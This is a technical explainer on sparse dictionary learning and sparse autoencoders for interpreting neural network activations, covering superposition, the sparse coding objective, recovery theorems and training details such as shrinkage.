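# Sparse dictionary learning for interpreting neural networks, and how it differs from basis-based methods

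## Activations, features and the choice of directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Interpretability researchers study these lists to find out what a network has learned. One way to do this is sparse dictionary learning, which describes each list as a sum of a few directions from a learned set that has more directions than the list has numbers. Basis-based methods instead assume that one new coordinate system, with no more directions than the list has numbers, is enough. Which approach fits depends on how networks store information, and the evidence on that is still incomplete.

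### Activation vectors and neurons

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces one vector per token. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector the outputs of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Inside the MLP, the network multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each output of this function is the activation of one neuron.

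A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and a direction is a vector of length one. The distance an activation vector extends along a direction is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For the vector (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A neuron corresponds to a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, so its value is the vector's coordinate along one axis.

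A feature is a property of the input that the network is hypothesized to represent and use, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a passage is in French. It would be most convenient if each neuron represented one feature, and some neurons seem to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites an InceptionV1 neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in the small language model it studies that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

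In some activation spaces, including the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes, because the axes have no special status. Suppose someone multiplies every word vector in a model by an invertible matrix, and multiplies the weights that act on those vectors by the inverse. Each axis now means something different, but the model's outputs are the same. In an MLP's neuron layer, the ReLU acts on each axis separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with the axes during training. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, and stress that features may still not align with them.

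Polysemantic neurons can arise in at least three ways, which cannot be distinguished by looking at the neurons alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest, in which two features that lie along the axes of a plane are both rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. A network may also hold more features than the layer has dimensions, so that some must overlap. Storing features along directions that are not at right angles is called superposition.

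The remaining cause is training, which can favor mixed neurons even without overcrowding. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron. This suggests why neurons stayed polysemantic when the same team had earlier tried to remove superposition by forcing networks to activate only one neuron at a time.

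### The evidence for linear directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the natural next candidate. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Mikolov and colleagues found that starting with the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though one direction encoded gender and another royalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two newer kinds of evidence. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries, succeed across many models and concepts. Researchers can also change a model's behavior in a chosen way by adding a single direction to its activations.

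There is also a theoretical argument for expecting features to lie along directions. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect such a feature in one step. A feature encoded nonlinearly would take several layers to decode.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. They find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Some apparent counterexamples have turned out to fit the hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues recall that Li and colleagues found features that did not seem to be directions, but Nanda and colleagues later found a different interpretation of the same features in which they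 were. A network may still store some quantities along a curve, but this poses the same difficulty for dictionaries and bases of single directions, so the question of linearity gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Bases and dictionaries

A basis is a set of independent directions, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. It has at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and it gives each activation vector exactly one description. If it has fewer directions than the layer has dimensions, the description leaves out any part of the vector that can't be made by combining those directions. Once the basis is fixed, finding a vector's coordinates is a routine calculation.

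A dictionary is a learned set of directions, called atoms. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the layer has dimensions, so there is no longer a unique way to write a vector as a combination of them. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, one can write the vector (3, 4) as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, as 5 times the third, or in infinitely many other ways. Sparse dictionary learning chooses among these by preferring few nonzero coefficients, which here favors using the third atom alone. The resulting list of coefficients, (0, 0, 5), is the sparse code, and each entry is a latent. Under suitable conditions, sparsity is enough to recover the directions that generated the data.

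Much of the literature uses "overcomplete basis" for such a dictionary and "feature" for a latent. It helps to distinguish latents from features, because a latent is the output of an algorithm and may not correspond to anything the network uses.

Several standard tools produce bases. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a large collection of activation vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It is fast and stable, but a network's features may not be at right angles to one another, and variance is a poor guide to information that matters only in certain contexts. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the vectors as mixtures of hidden signals and searches for directions, not necessarily at right angles, that make the signals statistically independent. Classical ICA assumes that there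 are exactly as many signals as dimensions, and it cannot separate signals that follow a bell curve.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The size of each stretch is a singular value, and a value of zero means that the matrix maps the corresponding input direction to zero. PCA in effect subtracts the average from the activation vectors and takes the SVD of the resulting table.

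These tools describe where the activations lie, while derivatives describe what the network does with them. A gradient lists the derivatives of one number, such as the loss, with respect to each entry of a vector, so it gives the effect of a small change in each entry. A Jacobian stacks the gradients of many outputs into a matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the derivative of output *i* with respect to input *j*. An SVD of the Jacobian between two layers thus ranks directions in the first layer by their effect on the second. This ranking can differ from PCA's ranking by variance. A direction along which activations vary a great deal may have no influence on anything downstream, in which case PCA keeps it and a method that uses the Jacobian can discard it.

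### Two hypotheses about storage

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) accept that features correspond to directions and that neurons are the wrong directions. They consider two possibilities. The network may have more features than dimensions, with the features sparsely active and in superposition. Alternatively, the features may form a basis that has no more members than there are dimensions but does not line up with the neurons. They acknowledge that interpretability results support the first possibility, but they test the second because the first is more complex.

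If the second hypothesis is right, the task is to find the correct change of coordinates, and the features need not be rare, so any number of them may be active at once. If the first is right, no change of coordinates can give every feature its own axis, and sparsity is necessary because without it nobody could work out which of the overlapping features produced a given vector. Bushnaq and colleagues mention in a footnote that a network might also mix the two, with many sparse features in one part of the activation space and a few dense ones in another.

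A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The overlaps cause interference, because when one feature is active, a reading along any overlapping direction picks up some of it.

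### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues studied when a network would represent more features than it has dimensions, despite the resulting interference between features. They built small networks whose features they knew in advance. The input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses *x* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx* with *m* dimensions, then reconstructs it as *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*), where *b* is a learned offset. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that the network assigns to feature *i*. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance that the experimenters choose. As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

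The control never used superposition. It stored the *m* most important features at right angles and left out the others, much as PCA would. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. With five features and two dimensions, it stored four features at 80 percent sparsity, in two pairs whose members pointed in exactly opposite directions. At 90 percent sparsity, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

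The explanation lies in two competing terms in the loss. For the linear network, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ*(*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*)²

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, and in the linear case it always costs at least as much as an extra feature brings in. The ReLU changes the balance. When a single feature is active, any overlap that pushes the reading of another feature below zero costs nothing, since the ReLU sets that reading to zero anyway. A negative offset can remove small positive overlaps in the same way.

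Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. Two features, each on with probability *p* and independent of the other, share one dimension with opposite signs, so *h* is the first minus the second. *h* is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and *h* is zero. The expected error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always decodes the other as off, so sharing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Without the ReLU, a decoder can account for at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

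Packing more features than dimensions into a space can fail when several features are active at once. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a decoder can perfectly recover any one of them when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

Sparsity is thus the main condition for superposition in these models. A feature's relative importance determines whether the network gives it its own dimension, makes it share one or drops it. The transitions between these outcomes are sharp, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes in physics. Networks can also compute with sparse features in superposition, as well as store them. In a further experiment, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features.

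The arrangement of features also depends on how they are correlated. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles when there are enough dimensions, so on a narrow enough range of inputs the network looks as though it has an ordinary basis. When there are too few dimensions, the network may merge two correlated features *a* and *b* into their principal component, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and drop the difference between them. When features are very dense, the solution becomes equivalent to PCA. Each of the two hypotheses therefore describes one regime of the same small network, and a real network's regime depends on how sparse and how correlated its features are.

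There is some reason to expect features in language to be very sparse. A language model may contain information about a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens, and there are very many such people. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but they were much less sure that the geometry seen in their experiments would. The research group Redwood Research repeated the experiments and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They also note that dictionary learning can yield interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so a large and readable dictionary does not prove that superposition is present.

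### From natural images to language models

Both approaches are older than the language models researchers now apply them to. In 1991, Elman used PCA, a basis-based method, to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Sparse dictionaries come from neuroscience and signal processing. In 1996, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of learned elements, and the results were surprisingly close to the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. According to Barez and colleagues, Yun and colleagues applied a related factorization to transformers in 2021, splitting the hidden states of the language model BERT into directions with non-negative coefficients.

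*Toy Models of Superposition* gave this work a clearer motive. If superposition is real, researchers can either train networks that avoid it or find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network after training. Elhage and colleagues described the second option as a fairly standard sparse coding problem of enormous size. Sharkey and colleagues (2022) and Cunningham and colleagues (2023) took up that option with sparse autoencoders, small networks that compute a sparse code in one step and rebuild the activation vector from the dictionary.

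Bricken and colleagues also chose a sparse autoencoder, after trying several classical algorithms. They wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors, and they worried that the classical algorithms might recover information that the network itself could not extract from its activations with only a weighted sum and a ReLU. From a layer of 512 neurons they learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In the same year, Bushnaq and colleagues instead built a basis from the variance of the activations and the Jacobians between layers.

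## The sparse coding objective and when it recovers the true directions

Sparse dictionary learning starts with a collection of activation vectors and has to find both the atoms and the codes. It does so by minimizing a single quantity. For a dictionary *W* whose columns are the atoms, an offset *b* and one code *z* for each activation vector *x*, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, defines this quantity as the average over all vectors of

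‖*Wz* + *b* − *x*‖² + 2λ‖*z*‖₁

where every atom must have length one and no latent may be negative.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. *Wz* is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its latent. The offset *b* is part of every reconstruction, so the atoms only have to account for what varies between inputs. The second term contains the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. λ sets the trade-off between reducing the error and keeping the latents small.

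Without the constraint on atom length, the penalty could be reduced indefinitely without making any code sparser. Doubling every atom and halving every latent, for example, leaves *Wz* unchanged but halves the penalty. Templeton and colleagues dropped the constraint and instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its atom. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same solutions up to scale. Latents are also usually required to be non-negative, based on the idea that a component contributes in only one direction. This constraint isn't essential, and it means that a property with two opposite poles needs two atoms.

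If the dictionary has a single atom and *x* − *b* extends a distance *a* along it, the best latent is *a* − λ, or zero if *a* is smaller than λ. The penalty therefore sets weak latents to zero and shrinks strong ones by λ.

### Choosing among exact codes

The earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the vector (3, 4) in infinitely many ways. Since the third atom equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, the code (3 − 0.6*t*, 4 − 0.8*t*, *t*) reconstructs the vector exactly for any *t*, and its entries are non-negative for *t* between 0 and 5. All these codes have zero squared error, so minimizing the error alone cannot determine which one to use.

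The L1 norm of the code is 7 − 0.4*t*, which is smallest at *t* = 5, where the code is (0, 0, 5) and one latent is active. A penalty on the squares of the latents is instead smallest at *t* = 2.5, where the code is (1.5, 2, 2.5) and all three latents are active.

L0, the number of active latents, is a more direct measure of sparsity, but it is very hard to minimize. Reducing a latent from 0.3 to 0.2 does not change the count, so an algorithm has no slope to follow. The obvious alternative is to try every subset of atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time, which allows about 3 × 10⁹⁶ subsets. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

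That result assumes a known dictionary. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is also NP-hard, and that even getting within a large factor of the best sparsity is hard. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, gave another hardness proof, by reduction from a graph-cutting problem. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how hard the problem is for the data a network actually produces.

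The L1 norm is a practical substitute for the number of active latents because it is convex. For a fixed dictionary, this makes the objective a convex function of the code, so any local minimum is also a global one and standard methods can find it. However, the code with the fewest active latents may not have the smallest L1 norm. Suppose a dictionary in three dimensions contains the three axes together with *p* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *q* = (0, −0.6, 0.8). The vector *p* + *q* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) has a code with two active latents and an L1 norm of 2. But 0.45 of the first axis, 0.25 of *p* and 0.8 of the third axis give the same vector, with three active latents and an L1 norm of 1.5. If the network had built the vector from *p* and *q*, minimizing the L1 norm would give the wrong code.

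### Alternating minimization

Learning the dictionary as well makes the problem non-convex. Reordering the atoms of a good dictionary gives an equally good one, but the average of the two is usually bad, which could not happen with a convex function. Dorrell points out that the problem can be rewritten as a convex one if the dictionary is wide enough, but the proof requires about *N*²/2 atoms for *N* activation vectors. For the 8 billion vectors Bricken and colleagues wanted to train on, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ atoms.

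The usual approach is to split the problem in two. If either the codes or the dictionary were known, finding the other would be an ordinary regression problem, an observation that appears in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (2017). Alternating minimization therefore starts with a guess at the dictionary and repeats two steps:

1. Keep *W* fixed and find the best sparse code for each activation vector.
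2. Keep the codes fixed and find the dictionary that gives the smallest squared error, then rescale its atoms to length one.

For the first step, one can minimize the L1 objective or use matching pursuit, a greedy method that works directly with the number of active latents. Matching pursuit picks the atom that best matches the vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. An orthogonal version refits all the chosen coefficients after each pick. For the vector (3, 4) above, the three atoms give readings of 3, 4 and 5, so the method picks the third atom and stops. It fails on *p* + *q* because the third axis gives a reading of 0.8, while *p* and *q* each give 0.52, so it picks that axis first and ends with the three axes instead of *p* and *q*.

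K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, changes the second step. It updates one atom at a time, together with that atom's coefficients, using an SVD of the error that remains when the atom is left out. Razaviyayn and colleagues note that K-SVD is not guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective. They propose a scheme that is guaranteed to reach one under mild assumptions.

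Alternation can find the true dictionary if it starts close enough. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) proved this in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* for the version that uses L1 for the codes and least squares for the dictionary. The region where their guarantee holds shrinks as 1/*s*², where *s* is the number of active atoms per sample. When the atoms do not overlap much, a separate method can provide a rough estimate of the dictionary as the starting point.

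The process can get stuck if it starts badly. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example for sparse autoencoders, where a second matrix, the encoder, produces the code. Two features lie along the axes of a plane and are never active together. One latent responds to both features, and its atom points halfway between them. The other latent never activates. The squared error is one half for each feature, but no change to the dictionary alone reduces it, and neither does a small change to the encoder alone. Tang and colleagues prove that such sticking points are common.

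### Coherence

Even when the true dictionary is known, the codes may be impossible to recover if the atoms overlap too much. The simplest measure of overlap is mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms. It is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular to each other and 1 if any two lie on the same line.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Three atoms in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5 and the coherence is 0.5. The true features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Because the atoms sum to zero, subtracting the same amount from every latent leaves the vector unchanged. The sparsest non-negative code is therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0), in which one feature is missing and the other two are too small. No algorithm can do better without more information. The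 paper's sparse autoencoder does worse, giving (0.3, 0, 0), because it computes each latent with a single weighted sum and a ReLU.

Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that the sparsest code is unique, and that minimizing the L1 norm finds it, if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms are active, where μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. This allows one active atom when μ = 0.5 and five when μ = 0.1. The guarantee is too strict for language models. Nelson and colleagues use 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. Any dictionary with those dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms, fewer than the 40 they use.

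Coherence is a pessimistic measure because it depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. The restricted isometry property instead requires that, for every code *z* with at most *k* active latents, the squared length of *Wz* is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the squared length of *z*. This makes the atoms in any small group nearly perpendicular to one another. Random dictionaries very probably have this property once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times *k* log(*m*/*k*), where *m* is the number of atoms. This is a much weaker requirement than coherence imposes, but a learned dictionary is not random, and checking every group of atoms is infeasible.

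### When the data determine the dictionary

Showing that the data also determine the dictionary is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, do this for noiseless data in which every vector is a sum of at most *k* of the *m* true atoms. They assume the spark condition, which requires that no two different codes with at most *k* active latents produce the same vector, and that the samples include enough different examples of every combination of *k* atoms. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of *m* atoms that reconstructs every sample with at most *k* active latents must be the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

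The proof is easy when only one atom is active at a time. The samples then lie on *m* different lines, one per atom. A competing dictionary must have an atom on each line, and since it has only *m* atoms, it has exactly one per line. For larger *k*, each combination of *k* atoms spans a *k*-dimensional subspace. With enough samples from that subspace, several of them must use the same *k* atoms in the competing dictionary, so those atoms span the same subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the individual atoms.

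The spark condition is mild. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary satisfies it when the space has at least 2*k* dimensions, although checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard. The sample requirement is much more demanding. Hillar and Sommer's random construction uses *k* + 1 samples for every set of *k* atoms, which is 135 samples for ten atoms with two active, but about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 atoms with 40 active.

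Garfinkle and Hillar relax several of these requirements. They allow noise, and prove that the error in the recovered atoms grows at most in proportion to the noise. The samples need not cover every combination of atoms, though each combination used in the proof still requires a very large number of samples. Their result also covers the problem of minimizing the total number of active latents. They must still limit the size of the dictionary, since a dictionary with one atom for every sample would always fit perfectly.

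Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a learned dictionary may be the wrong size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if the true dictionary uses at most *K* atoms per vector, and all combinations occur in sufficient variety, no well-behaved dictionary can fit all the vectors exactly with fewer than *K* atoms each. To fit them exactly, a well-behaved dictionary with fewer atoms in total than the true one needs at least 2*K* atoms for some vectors.

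They also prove that a dictionary that is too small can still recover the most common atoms. The guarantee covers any atom that occurs more often than a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the *m* most common, where *m* is now the size of the learned dictionary. The theorem assumes that the learner uses the right *K* and gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It also assumes that, for every pair of features, the data include examples of each one occurring without the other. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only on the order of √*m* atoms, though many more were recoverable in simulations.

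If there is a common set of underlying atoms, dictionaries trained on different data should share some of them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, not on the inner layers of a language model. Between 26 and 59 percent of the atoms had a close match in a dictionary trained on other texts. For PCA directions, the share was at most 15 percent, with a median of 1 percent. These results fit the idea of common atoms and show how strongly a basis built from variance depends on the choice of data.

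Most of these theorems limit the number of active latents, whereas the objective at the start of this section penalizes their sum. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimum of that objective must satisfy, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. One condition limits how closely the atoms in a two-atom dictionary can align. Suppose the second latent ranges from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, and never falls below 0.4 while the first is off. The cosine between the atoms can then be at most (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. If both latents are sometimes off together, the limit rises to 1, which allows any degree of alignment. Features that never switch off together may therefore be merged when their directions are similar, even if the network represents them separately.

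### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need separate theorems because their encoders cannot compute every possible code. Cui and colleagues study a simple version that uses the same matrix to compute the code and to rebuild the vector, with no offset and no L1 penalty. They assume that the features are independent and equally sparse, and that no two true directions have a positive cosine. As the probability that a feature is off approaches 1, the true directions become an optimal solution, and the only one if there are exactly as many latents as features. This happens because almost every vector then contains at most one active feature, so no other feature interferes with it.

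With less sparsity, the recovered values are wrong even when the directions are right. In another of their examples, one feature has its own dimension and two others share a dimension with opposite signs. True values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature looks weaker than the first, which could mislead anyone who interprets a vector by its largest latent.

Tang and colleagues allow separate matrices for encoding and rebuilding, and do not require independent features. They show that the true directions give near-zero error when features are very sparse and overlap little. But when there are more latents than features, other solutions can also reach zero error, and some contain none of the true directions. For instance, if two features lie along the axes of a plane, four atoms along the diagonals can rebuild either feature exactly from two active latents.

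This is consistent with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which limits both the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents. An L1 penalty would also rule out the diagonal atoms, because the latents sum to 1.41 with them and to 1 with the true atom. Tang and colleagues' main analysis has no L1 penalty.

Their experiments suggest that recovery depends heavily on the training method. They generated vectors from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each active 1 percent of the time, and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents. A version that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents recovered 85 percent of the true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while the standard ReLU version recovered none. About ten features were active at once, more than the theorem covers, so recovery is possible outside its conditions.

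Nelson and colleagues ask the more modest question of when two separately trained autoencoders will agree. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because some dictionaries allow two encoders to rebuild the data equally well with different codes. The autoencoders will agree on both the dictionary and the codes if the reconstruction error is small, the active atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and a weaker form of the restricted isometry property holds. This form covers only combinations of atoms that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate it from samples.

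### Where language models strain the assumptions

The autoencoder theorems require extreme sparsity. The approximation Tang and colleagues use assumes that at most one feature is active per vector on average. Dictionaries for language models typically use dozens of latents per vector. Latents are not features, but a passage of text very likely has more than one property worth representing.

The assumption about angles is also hard to satisfy. An *n*-dimensional space can hold at most 2*n* directions if no two have a positive cosine, so Cui and colleagues' uniqueness theorem cannot apply to a layer with more than twice as many features as dimensions. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 256 times as many atoms as the layer had neurons. Learned dictionaries also tend to contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because latents cannot be negative. Nelson and colleagues point out that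 such pairs push the coherence close to 1.

Features in language are not independent either, and many are nested. A text about John Coltrane is also about jazz and about music, so the narrow feature never occurs without the broad ones. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs among the latents of their largest dictionary for one of the embedding models. Nesting makes the directions themselves ambiguous. If feature *j* occurs only when feature *i* does, then for any non-negative number *c*,

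*zᵢaᵢ* + *zⱼaⱼ* = (*zᵢ* + *czⱼ*)*aᵢ* + *zⱼ*(*aⱼ* − *caᵢ*)

Both sides describe the same vector with the same number of active latents, but the second atom points in a different direction. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary can still recover which inputs activate each feature, though not the feature's exact direction. The same nesting causes absorption, in which a broad latent stays off on inputs where a narrower one is active instead.

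Finally, the theorems assume that a sparse sum of atoms fits the activations exactly or almost exactly. Nelson and colleagues tested this assumption with an encoder that refines its code over several steps. On synthetic vectors from a random dictionary, the mean squared error fell to 0.001 and separately trained autoencoders learned almost identical dictionaries. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same design had an error of 0.148, the lowest of the four designs they compared, but its dictionaries matched one another less closely than those of the other three. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to optimization, rather than to a limit on what the encoder can express.

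## How a sparse autoencoder computes and learns its code

Alternating minimization solves a new optimization problem for every activation vector, which is slow when there are billions of them. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a one-step encoder, which is trained together with the dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortized inference. Most of the computation for finding codes happens during training, and each new vector then needs only a matrix multiplication and a threshold.

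### From an activation vector to an update

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the model and record one vector per token at a chosen layer, usually from the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output. They normally leave some vectors out. The first token of a sequence often produces a vector far longer than the rest, and because the loss squares the error, a few such vectors could dominate training. The Qwen Team removed vectors of extreme length when it trained *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a cutoff of ten times a reference length. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained without start, end and padding tokens.

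Researchers then multiply all the remaining vectors by a single number. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues chose this number so that the average squared length was one. Raw vectors from different layers can differ in length by orders of magnitude, and rescaling makes it possible to reuse the same training settings across layers.

The encoder then computes the code,

*z* = ReLU(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

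and the decoder rebuilds the vector from it:

*x′* = W_dec *z* + b_dec

For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of *x*, using one row of W_enc as the weights, and adds an offset from b_enc. The columns of W_dec are the atoms.

For the earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), an encoder could have rows (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with all offsets at zero. For the vector (3, 4), the readings are −1, −0.5 and 5. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which leaves the code (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The encoder's first row differs from the first atom. It subtracts the second coordinate, so the first latent stays off for vectors along the third atom.

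The loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the latents, as in the sparse coding objective. With λ = 0.3, the loss for this vector is 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3. The training program averages the loss over a batch of vectors, calculates its derivative with respect to every weight and offset, and changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch.

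McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096 vectors. They rescaled every atom to length one after each update and raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 50,000 steps. They initially set each encoder row equal to the matching dictionary atom, then let the two diverge during training.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes for a recent open release. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms at three locations in every layer. They aimed for 80 or 160 active latents per token and trained on 90 percent of a 10-billion-token sample, in batches of 20,480 tokens. The encoder and decoder matrices of one of the larger residual-stream autoencoders together contain about 268 million weights.

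Other autoencoders were trained on widely varying amounts of data. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists public autoencoders trained on 8.2 billion tokens for the small Pythia models. Each run in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) used about 123 million tokens and took around three hours on one H100 GPU.

The compute needed for training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of steps, so under a fixed compute budget, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues found that, as the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They judged this by the training loss, which they regarded as a useful but imperfect proxy for dictionary quality.

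### Shrinkage

In the example above, the reconstruction is perfect, but the next update would still reduce the third latent. Lowering it from 5 to 4.7 adds 0.09 to the squared error and cuts the penalty by 0.18, so the loss falls from 3 to 2.91. The resulting systematic underestimate is called shrinkage.

The earlier result for a single atom, that the best latent is λ less than the distance *a* the vector extends along it, comes from the loss as a function of the latent:

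(*z* − *a*)² + 2λ*z*

The derivative of the loss, 2(*z* − *a*) + 2λ, is zero at *z* = *a* − λ. With *a* = 2 and λ = 0.3, the best latent is therefore 1.7, which has a loss of 1.11, compared with 1.2 for the correct value of 2.

Every active latent shrinks by the same amount, so weaker latents lose a larger share of their value. A true value of 2 falls to 1.7, a loss of 15 percent, while a true value of 0.4 falls to 0.1, a loss of 75 percent. A higher λ makes the code sparser but also increases the shrinkage, because λ controls both which latents are on and how large they are.

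### Other rules for switching latents on

Several newer designs separate these two decisions, including the Gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each latent, it computes one value that determines whether the latent is on and another that sets its size. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first value, so it no longer shrinks the latent's size. Because the on/off step has no gradient for training to use, the design needs an extra loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the vector from the first values alone.

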